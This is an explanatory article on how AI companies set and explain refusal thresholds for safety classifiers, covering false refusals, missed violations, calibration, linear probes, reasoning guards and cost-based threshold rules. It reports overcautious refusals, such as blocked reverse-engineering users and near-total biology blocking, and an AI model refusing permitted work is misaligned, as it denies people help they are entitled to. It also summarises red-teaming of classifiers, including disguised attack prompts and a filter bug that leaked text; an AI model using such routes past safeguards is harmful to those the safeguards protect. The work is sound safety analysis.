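# When an AI assistant should refuse: setting the risk threshold and explaining the refusal

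## What a refusal gate is and the two errors it makes

Companies that offer AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid some uses, such as getting help to build weapons or break into other people's computers. To enforce these rules, they often run a second, usually smaller AI model, called a classifier, alongside the assistant. The classifier gives each exchange between user and assistant a violation score, which is higher when the exchange is more likely to break a stated rule. The company sets a threshold, and when a score reaches it, the system acts, most simply by withholding the answer. The classifier, threshold and action together make up a refusal gate.

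A refusal gate blocks some allowed requests and lets through some forbidden ones. How many errors of each kind it makes depends on how good the classifier is and where the company sets the threshold.

### Two recipes

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that introduced the company's gates to the public, gives an example of the rules behind them, which allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Requests for the two recipes share most of their words, so a list of banned words would do a poor job of telling them apart. The same difficulty arises in every sensitive subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a description of a freely available classifier, points out that topics such as self-harm or cyber abuse each contain both harmful and legitimate requests, which a classifier has to separate.

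In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.80. The question about the condiment scores 0.02, so the user gets the answer and never learns that there was a gate. The question about the gas scores 0.97, so the system withholds the answer, or cuts it off if the assistant has already begun. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build applications on Claude, shows what the application receives after a refusal: a marker that the reply is a refusal, usually the name of a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation. The application's developers decide what the user reads.

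Both of those requests are easy to classify. But a pupil writing about the First World War might ask how mustard gas injures the lungs, which the rule allows. If the question scores 0.84 and the gate blocks it, the error is a false refusal. Someone who does want the weapon might ask a bland question about one step of the work. If that question scores 0.55 and gets an answer, the error is a missed violation.

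A gate can also fail in its action, after the score and threshold have correctly flagged harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, describes offering outsiders money to break a prototype. In one report, which at first looked like a general method for getting past the prototype, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but the surrounding software had a fault and went on sending up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments in which such models write).

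### What the classifier reads

The simplest refusal gate scores the prompt before the assistant answers. This can block a request before any text appears, but the gate has to predict from the prompt what the answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues paired a prompt classifier with a second classifier that reads only the answer. At each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate passes the threshold, so users can see a reply break off mid-sentence.

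Classifying the prompt and the answer separately can miss harmful answers, because some, such as those written in code words, look innocent without the question that prompted them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches as the assistant writes it, each time together with the prompt. This used about 50% more computing than the older pair, which is one reason they then built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes on only the suspicious cases.

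Scoring a reply as it is being written can also cut off harmless answers, because a long answer gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake and a single false alarm ends the reply. In training one of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its output over 16 tokens at a time, so that one isolated high score would not cause a whole text to be flagged.

### Refusals that come from the assistant itself

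Assistants also refuse without any gate. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that in training the model "learns to decline assistance with harmful illegal activities". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models a "refusal boundary", under which they complied fully or refused outright depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI has since changed the method, and its accompanying post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, compares two models on a request for the electrical details of igniting fireworks. The older model, o3, treated the request as benign and worked out the currents. GPT-5, trained to give the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety rules, declined to supply the figures and pointed to the manufacturer's data sheets and the applicable standards.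 GPT-5 therefore complied in part, without a separate classifier having to intervene.

An engineer can't look up and adjust a threshold for a trained refusal, because the behaviour sits in the model as a whole. Changing it takes more training or new instructions. A classifier refusal comes from a filter outside the model. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". A filter may stop the assistant halfway through a good answer.

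Anthropic added classifiers as a second layer because attackers could get past Claude's trained refusals. In its 2025 test, the company generated 10,000 prompts that disguised forbidden requests. Claude's training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to more than 95%. The test included many of the most effective attacks known at the time, so the 14% figure doesn't show how often trained refusals block a plain request for something forbidden.

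Developers can easily tell a classifier's refusal from the model's own. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms: a classifier refusal arrives with its own marker, a request that fails a validity check returns an error code, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Users see only what the application displays. An earlier edition of *Handle streaming refusals* stated that a classifier refusal came with no message and left developers to write one. A line like "I can't help with that" may therefore be the model's own sentence or a stock phrase the developer wrote for classifier refusals. A hosting company can also add its own filter. Google Cloud runs one for images of child sexual abuse on the Claude models it hosts, separate from Anthropic's filters.

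The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A user who mistakes a classifier's block for the assistant's judgement may argue with the assistant, which had no part in the block. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests that people whose messages a classifier has stopped switch to an older model, reword the message with more context, or report the error.

### Counting the errors

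Suppose a gate has handled 10,000 exchanges, and careful reviewers have since determined which ones broke the rule. The counts are again invented.

| | Broke the rule | Allowed by the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocked | 80 | 99 (false refusals) | 179 |
| Gate let through | 20 (missed violations) | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false refusal rate is the share of allowed exchanges that the gate blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of violations that it blocks, here 80 out of 100. Each of these rates is calculated within one column of the table. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the gate blocks, rightly or wrongly, here 179 out of 10,000, or 1.79%. The base rate describes the users rather than the gate. It is the share of all traffic that actually breaks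 the rule, here 1%.

Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that broke the rule. In the top row, that is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The gate wrongly blocks only one harmless exchange in a hundred, but more than half of its blocks are wrong because harmless exchanges are so much more common than ones that break the rule.

Published figures do not always distinguish between these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on a month of live traffic, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of that work, gives the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false refusal rate. The error matters little when violations are rare, because the false refusal rate can then hardly exceed the flag rate. But precision can't be calculated from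 a flag rate alone, since nearly all of those refusals could have been mistaken, or nearly all correct.

Catch rates are harder to come by, because someone has to find the violations that got through. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports one attempt, a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after answering. It picked out 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The yardstick here is another classifier, so a violation that escaped both counts against neither. (The system passes conversations on for investigation and blocks nothing, so it is not itself a gate.)

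A classifier is well calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match what reviewers find. For example, about 80% of exchanges that score about 0.8 should break the rule. A classifier can rank exchanges in the right order and still be badly calibrated. "Calibrate" can also mean setting a threshold to produce a chosen refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the word this way when they "calibrate" a threshold to refuse 0.1% of traffic on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Setting the threshold this way doesn't show whether 80% of exchanges that score 0.8 break the rule.

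### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Raising the threshold on the gate in the table might cut false refusals from 99 to 30, but the gate would catch only 60 violations instead of 80. With a lower threshold, it might catch 95 violations but make 495 false refusals. This trade-off remains as long as the classifier and the rule are fixed. Every exchange that scores above the higher threshold also scores above the lower one, so lowering the threshold can only add blocks, and some of these will be of allowed exchanges unless the classifier separates allowed exchanges from violations perfectly.

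A better classifier changes the scores, so it can reduce both errors at once, which moving the old threshold cannot do. For example, it might catch 90 violations with 50 false refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens in practice. They set their older pair of classifiers and the newer exchange classifier to the same refusal rate on WildChat. On live traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. At the older rate they would have found about four in that many attempts, so the result is better evidence that the newer system is harder to attack than of how much harder it is. The final system did better still against attackers, with one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but it refused 0.050%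 of live traffic, slightly more than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% fall in refusals, measured from the 0.38% it reported for its first system in 2025. Measured from the 0.073% in the newer paper, the fall is about a third. The 0.38% was also an unreliable baseline, because it was an increase of 19 conversations over the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic called statistically insignificant.

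Changing the rule can also reduce false refusals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for a model the company released in September 2026, and attributes part of the drop to a decision that users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. That decision moves exchanges from one column of the table to the other. An operator who reports fewer false refusals may have a more accurate classifier, a higher threshold or a more permissive rule, and readers cannot tell which from the reported figure alone.

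### Who bears each error

A false refusal harms the person who asked. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* collects complaints from people who reverse-engineer the software on devices they own. One said that OpenAI had banned his account after he used its coding tool, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that users should not be banned merely for reverse-engineering devices, and called the blocks largely accidental. A security consultant said that overcautious safeguards were pushing him towards models he could run on his own hardware. If he switches, the company loses a customer and can no longer screen his requests. A biologist whom the gate blocks by mistake can also be charged for an empty reply, because Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the user receives no text. It justifies the charge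 by citing the few false positives it measures in that category.

A missed violation harms people outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that someone breaks into or, in extreme cases, the victims of a biological weapon. They do not know that a gate existed, so they cannot complain that it failed. Operators therefore hear far more about wrongful refusals than about missed violations, and a company that relied on complaints alone would keep raising its risk threshold and refusing fewer requests.

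Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model that it judged could give real help to someone developing such a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. As a safety margin, the gate deliberately blocked content that was very probably harmless so that fewer violations would slip past. A later revision of the rules and the classifier cut the biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no figure for missed violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk to other people rose.

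Whoever runs a refusal gate must decide where to set the threshold, which determines how much of each error to accept and on whose behalf. They must also decide what to tell the person refused, without knowing whether that person is the pupil writing the history essay or someone who wants the gas.

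## Writing the rule and getting a usable score

A one-sentence ban on help with chemical weapons doesn't settle whether a student may ask how mustard gas injures the lungs. To settle such questions, an operator divides the subject into categories and writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests. The history of gas warfare and the treatment of casualties might be allowed, and production methods forbidden. Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity, for instance, distinguish four categories of use. Borderline examples are the most useful, since even a poor classifier can tell that a request for a mustard gas recipe is forbidden.

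### From examples to a classifier

A classifier learns from thousands of exchanges, each labeled as allowed or as a violation. Human reviewers can collect and label real exchanges, but few users ask about nerve agents, so developers often have language models write them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on such synthetic exchanges.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the bank Capital One built such a training set. They had a model expand each category in publicly available safety datasets into several descriptions that differed in wording and scope. They paired each user message with descriptions of its own category and a few from other categories. One model then judged whether the message broke each described rule and gave its reasons, and another model checked the result. The team pruned the set until the proportions of violations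 and of difficult cases matched their targets. Human annotators reviewed the quality of the verdicts.

Training adjusts the classifier until violations in the set tend to score high and allowed exchanges low. Many classifiers learn one fixed rule this way, so changing the rule requires new labels and more training. AdaGuard instead takes the text of the rule as input along with the message, so an operator can edit the rule at any time. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports a test of the same approach on rules the classifier had not seen. The test used F1, a single score that is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. DynaGuard scored 72.5 out of 100, while GuardReasoner, a classifier of the same size trained on ordinary safety data, scored 51.1. DynaGuard's developers built the test themselves and trained on similar material, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

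### When labellers disagree

Suppose five reviewers label 1,000 exchanges. They agree on 900, but on each of the other 100, three reviewers see a violation and two do not, and nothing in the text distinguishes these 100 from one another. If the gate blocks all 100, an average reviewer will count 40 false refusals. If it allows them all, that reviewer will count 60 missed violations. No threshold can produce fewer than 40 errors on these exchanges. Labeling them by majority vote doesn't remove the disagreement, because the next reviewer will still dispute two in five of the labels.

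Wrong labels do the most damage when an operator wants very few false refusals. If 20 of the 10,000 exchanges labelled "allowed" in a test set actually break the rule, a perfect classifier would block those 20 and appear to have a false refusal rate of 0.2%. An operator aiming for 0.1% would then raise the threshold until ten of those violations got through.

Random errors in the training labels are less serious than disagreement over borderline cases. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) deliberately corrupted a large fraction of the labels, and a small classifier still kept a strong F1. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas disagreement recurs on the same borderline cases. More labels of the same kind won't resolve those cases, so someone has to go back to the rule and decide them.

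Comparing verdicts from several models takes little effort and can help find hard cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues sampled verdicts from three models and labeled each pair of message and rule as easy or hard based on how often the verdicts agreed. This can miss hard cases, because all three models may give the same verdict when human reviewers would dispute it.

### Reading a score from a language model

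Many classifiers are themselves language models, which researchers call guards. A guard reads the exchange and writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". One word leaves an operator with no threshold to move, but the model computes more than the word. Before it writes anything, it assigns a number, called a logit, to every token that could come next. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, supplied the opening of the guard's answer so that the next token had to be the verdict, and then read the logits of the two possible words. The violation score is

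p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe". Logits of 4 and 1 give a score of 0.95. Only the difference between them matters, here 3, which statisticians call the log-odds of the score.

An operator could also ask the guard to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but this works badly at strict settings. Chegini and colleagues tried both methods on QwQ-32B, a general-purpose model, with its reasoning switched off. When they allowed a false refusal rate of at most 1%, scores from logits caught 30.6% of violations and stated confidence caught 10.0%. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none. Models tend to repeat a few numbers. If 3% of harmless messages all receive a 95, the threshold can only block all of them or none.

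A score from logits can still measure the wrong thing. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 classify replies that consisted of a single space. A blank reply is harmless whatever the prompt, but the model gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. Its score therefore depended largely on the prompt.

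### Reading a score from the assistant's activations

A linear probe needs no separate guard. As an assistant processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for the constant. The total inside the brackets is the log-odds of the score.

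Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations the assistant has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. They tested a probe on roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. It did almost as well as a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

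### Why one spike could block a whole answer

When a classifier scores an answer token by token, longer answers are more likely to contain a false spike in the risk score. Suppose the classifier produces a false spike on one token in 10,000, independently each time. If a single spike ends the reply, the gate will cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

Smoothing prevents most of this. Suppose a harmless answer has log-odds of −4 at each token, a score of 0.02, until one unusual token jumps to +6, a score above 0.99. With a threshold of 0.80, the unsmoothed classifier stops the answer. If the system averages the log-odds over 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues did in training their probe, the average rises only to −3.4, a score of 0.03, and the answer continues.

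Smoothing also delays the response to real violations. If the answer turns harmful and every token from then on has log-odds of +6, the averaged score passes 0.80 at the ninth harmful token. In practice, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the system stores only one number between tokens.

Another difficulty is that each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange at every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions, ordinary training would push the paragraph's score towards 0.5, because it appears once under each label. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. The probe can then score a harmless opening low without a penalty, but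 it is penalized heavily for a confidently high score anywhere in a harmless answer. Weighting and smoothing each improved the probe, and together they worked best.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence departs from its accuracy. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict, so a violation score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence that the exchange is allowed. The method sorts verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

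ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If 800 verdicts have 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, the gap is 5 points. If another 200 have 70% confidence and 60% are right, the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6%.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards in 2024 and found all of them overconfident to some degree. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 on prompts written to get past safeguards, but with a calibration error of 34.9%. Newer guards can do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75% for its own guard. WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard had less reliable confidence, though both were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison.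 The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which matter to anyone who sets a high threshold and which an average over all verdicts can hide.

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T, which pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. The pupil's question about mustard gas, for example, scored 0.84 against a threshold of 0.80. Its log-odds are ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. With T = 2 they become 0.83, which corresponds to a score of 0.70. This is below the threshold, so the assistant would answer the question.

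But the same change turns an old score of 0.80 into 0.67. If the operator moves the threshold to 0.67 as well, the gate makes exactly the decisions it made before. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the exchanges alone, so it cannot make a classifier better at telling violations from allowed requests. It can make a score of 0.70 mean that about seven in ten such exchanges break the rule, at least on traffic like the sample used to choose T. (Where violations are rarer than in that sample, the operator also has to correct the scores for the base rate.)

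Developers choose the value of T that makes the labels most probable on a set of labelled exchanges the classifier did not train on. That value may not work as well on other data. When Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the rest, WildGuard's error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the best guard's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one, a slope that multiplies the log-odds and a constant that is added to them. The constant lets it also correct a classifier whose scores are all too high or all too low. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used it on a monitor that scores an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. It cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, to 1.3%. They preferred it to isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, because they had only 60 examples to fit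 and a flexible curve might have overfit them. Their plans came from nine templates, so the error on real plans could well be larger.

Developers can also train for calibration from the start. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained with a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. A threshold tuned on development data stayed meaningful on unfamiliar formats, whereas without the penalty the guard's confidence was unstable across formats.

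### A guard with nothing to tune

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Developers hope this makes the verdict more accurate, but it can make the score unusable. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons first, with ResponseGuard, which doesn't. GuardReasoner-VL has 3 billion parameters. ResponseGuard, which Na built, has 2 billion, reads the request, the reply and any image in one pass, and outputs only a score. Both learned from the same 123,093 examples, but Na removed the written reasoning before training ResponseGuard.

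ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL judged replies almost equally well, with F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL took about ten seconds.

ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. In contrast, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were zero or one. When Na limited false refusals to 1% of harmless exchanges, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that normally caught 80 of every 100 violations would then catch about eight.

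A guard can be accurate overall and still give so many exchanges the same score that the operator can't usefully adjust the threshold. Suppose 80% of violations and 8% of harmless exchanges score exactly 1. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 would both give a false refusal rate of at least 8%. To get down to 1%, the operator would have to separate exchanges that have the same score. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it moves tied scores together.

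Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit. The two guards also use different underlying models. Good calibration doesn't make ResponseGuard ready for use at every threshold. When Na used it to rescore replies after each sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Its scores can also be used to choose which cases to leave unjudged. When the half of the cases with the least certain scores were left unjudged, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

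Chegini and colleagues made a closer comparison by running the same model, Llama 3 8B, with and without reasoning. After training on safety data, it was right 80.6% of the time with reasoning and 76.9% without. At a false refusal rate of 1%, however, it caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without. To see why, they cut off the reasoning after each token and read the score. For one harmless message, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model reasoned toward the wrong verdict. Errors like this score as high as the clearest violations, so no threshold can separate them.

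Before the safety training, reasoning lowered the share of violations the model caught from 31.8% to 29.5%. The gap was much larger after the training, so most of it came from the training.

### Where reasoning guards do better

Reasoning may help most with rules that a guard hasn't seen before. On such rules, AdaGuard's F1 rose from 86.6 to 88.2 when it reasoned about every one. Reasoning only about the rules it predicted would be hard gave the same F1 and cut the average time from 11.6 seconds to 7.5. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a gain of 1.2 points for a small guard that reasons without writing its reasoning out. In Na's comparison, GuardReasoner-VL was ahead on prompts, by 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images.

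Reasoning doesn't always help. In the earlier of the two studies, Na trained the same small language model both ways and got F1 scores of 81.35 with written reasoning and 81.42 without it. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested an open guard from OpenAI on their unseen rules, its F1 score fell from 86.7 at the lowest reasoning setting to 77.7 at the highest. All of these F1 scores describe guards at a single threshold, so they don't show how much room an operator would have to move it.

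The best evidence for reasoning at a strict setting comes from another task Chegini and colleagues tested, checking whether a source text supported an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a false positive rate of 1%. The model made few false alarms on this task, so there were few confident errors to force a stricter threshold. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the figure to 79.2%.

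They recommend this averaging as a remedy, but it doesn't always perform best on safety data. At the 1% limit, Qwen2.5-32B, another general-purpose model, caught 33.0% of violations with averaging, 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging also requires running the guard twice. Na suggests running a fast guard on every reply and saving the reasoning for prompts whose intent is unclear.

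## Setting the threshold

When an operator can read scores as probabilities, the costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should be.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an exchange breaks the rule, C_false the cost of a false refusal and C_missed the cost of a missed violation. Blocking is a mistake only if the exchange was allowed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Answering is a mistake only if the exchange was a violation, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Blocking is cheaper when

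p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed violation is as bad as 999 false refusals, the threshold is 0.001. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The gate that blocked the pupil's question about mustard gas had a threshold of 0.80. If its scores were calibrated, that threshold would suit only someone who thought a false refusal was four times as bad as a missed violation.

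*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs and benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20, because the refusal may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On a $1,000 payment, refusing an honest customer therefore leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and refusing a fraudster leaves it $1,020 better off. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 / (40 + 1,020), or about 4%, so it should refuse some large payments that are very probably honest. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40%.

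Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which an operator could easily do with refusals. If a useful answer is worth 1, a refusal forgoes 1. An operator who counts both a gain of 1 for answering and a loss of 1 for refusing counts the same value twice. This doubles C_false and raises the threshold in the first example from 0.001 to 0.002.

The rule so far allows only two actions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that can also decline to classify a case. Chow called this a "reject", but here it corresponds to sending an exchange to a reviewer, and the user may still get an answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the model in which each error has a penalty and the system minimizes the expected total.

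Suppose a review is a fifth as bad as a false refusal and the reviewer is always right. If a missed violation is still as bad as 999 false refusals, the gate should allow an answer when p is below 0.0002, block when p is above 0.80, and send everything in between to review. A threshold of 0.80 for outright refusal can therefore make sense after all, if the operator has a low-penalty option for the cases below it. Hossain and colleagues include such penalties in the loss for their monitor of AI agents, with 1 for blocking a plan and 0.3 for asking the user to confirm it.

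Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. A similar relation holds for a refusal gate with calibrated scores. Exchanges right at the threshold have a probability of being prohibited equal to the threshold, so if an operator lowers it slightly from 0.001, about 999 of the next 1,000 exchanges blocked will be ones the policy allows. If answering a prohibited exchange is 999 times as harmful as blocking an allowed one, blocking these 1,000 exchanges does about as much harm as answering them.

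### Why most blocks can be wrong

In a hypothetical set of a million exchanges, 100 break the rule. At one threshold, a classifier catches 95% of violations and has a false refusal rate of 0.1%. It blocks 95 violations and about 1,000 allowed requests, so its precision is 95 out of 1,095, or 8.7%. At a higher threshold, the same classifier catches 80% of violations and has a false refusal rate of 0.01%. It blocks 80 violations and about 100 allowed requests, so its precision is 44%.

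The higher threshold looks much better to anyone who reviews the blocked requests, but it misses 15 more violations. The lower threshold catches those 15 but adds 900 false refusals, or 60 for each extra violation caught. It is the better choice only if a missed violation does more harm than about 60 false refusals. The table gives the total harm from each choice, measured in false refusals.

| Cost of one missed violation | No gate | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
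|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 300 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 20,100 |

At a cost of 10, the lower threshold does more harm than having no gate. At 1,000, it is clearly the best choice, even though more than nine in ten of its blocks are wrong. An operator therefore cannot choose a threshold based on precision alone.

Weighing missed violations against false refusals gives the same answer. Of the 915 exchanges between the two thresholds, 15 are violations, so blocking them all would produce 60 false refusals for each violation stopped. Blocking them is therefore justified if one missed violation is worse than 60 false refusals.

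The break-even point depends on the base rate. If only ten of the million exchanges broke the rule, the lower threshold would catch one or two more violations for the same 900 false refusals. A missed violation would then have to be about 600 times as bad as a false refusal to justify the lower threshold.

### Correcting a score trained on balanced data

Developers often train classifiers on sets in which half the examples are violations. In real traffic the share might be one in 10,000, so scores that were accurate on the training mix are far too high. Elkan's correction is easiest to write in odds, where the odds of p are p / (1 − p). For a classifier trained on half violations and half allowed exchanges,

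real odds = raw odds × b / (1 − b)

where b is the base rate in real traffic. Take a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 999 to 1. The cost rule puts the threshold at p = 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. The base rate is odds of 1 to 9,999. The raw odds at the threshold must therefore be 9,999 / 999, or about 10, which is a raw score of about 0.909.

An operator who applied a threshold of 0.001 directly to the raw score would block almost everything with any hint of danger. An operator who left the threshold at 0.5 would still block exchanges whose real probability of being dangerous is 1 in 10,000, no higher than average.

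The base rate matters a great deal here, and an operator usually knows it only roughly. With the same cost ratio, the raw threshold would be:

| Base rate | Raw threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.909 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The correction subtracts the same constant from the log-odds of every score (9.2 in the worked example), so, like temperature scaling, it doesn't change the order of the exchanges. *Adjusting for base rates*, a blog post that implements Elkan's formula in a few lines of code, notes that people who build clinical prediction models make this correction by changing the intercept of a regression.

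Elkan assumes that only the base rate differs between the training set and real traffic. That is doubtful for a classifier trained on violations written by language models. If real violations are blander than synthetic ones, the classifier will score them lower, and their corrected probabilities will be too low.

A developer could instead change the proportions in the training set. To make a score of 0.5 correspond to a real probability of 0.001, Elkan's formula requires cutting the number or weight of allowed examples in a representative set to 1/999 of its original value. For the methods the paper studied, Elkan recommends against this and advises training on the data as they are, then applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities. If a classifier ranks cases well but gives extreme probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by trial on labelled data.

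### When nobody can price the harm

The cost rule needs a number for C_missed, and nobody has one for the worst harms. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, remark that it can be "difficult or immoral" to assign such costs. They are writing about illnesses, but the remark applies equally to help with a chemical weapon. One person might judge a missed violation to be as bad as 10,000 false refusals, and another as bad as ten million. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first figure gives a raw threshold of 0.5, which is an ordinary gate, and the second gives 0.001, which means refusing nearly the whole subject.

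One option Feng and colleagues describe is to set the cost ratio by how rare violations are. If one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, missing it would count as much as 9,999 false refusals. This ratio is easy to calculate but has nothing to do with harm, since missing an insult would count as much as missing an equally rare recipe for nerve gas. An operator who leaves a classifier trained on balanced data at a threshold of 0.5 adopts the same ratio, perhaps without noticing.

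Choosing the threshold that scores best on a benchmark also hides the consequences of errors. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports thresholds that maximize macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. This calculation doesn't account for how serious each error is or for the share of harmful prompts in real traffic. The paper calls its thresholds exploratory because they were tuned on the same data used to evaluate them.

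Every threshold still implies a judgment about how many false refusals are as bad as one missed violation. Someone who picks the higher threshold in the million-exchange example is treating a missed violation as less bad than 60 false refusals, even if they never write the number down. Working this number out from the threshold at least shows the operator what they would have to defend. The rule also explains why a company might want a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did for biology on Claude Fable 5. If C_missed is enormous, blocking content that is very probably harmless does less expected harm than allowing it.

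### A budget for false refusals

Operators who don't want to put a number on how bad each kind of error is can limit the rate of one and make the rate of the other as low as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which the two statisticians developed for testing hypotheses. For example, an operator might decide to block at most 0.1% of the exchanges that its policy allows, and catch as many violations as that limit permits.

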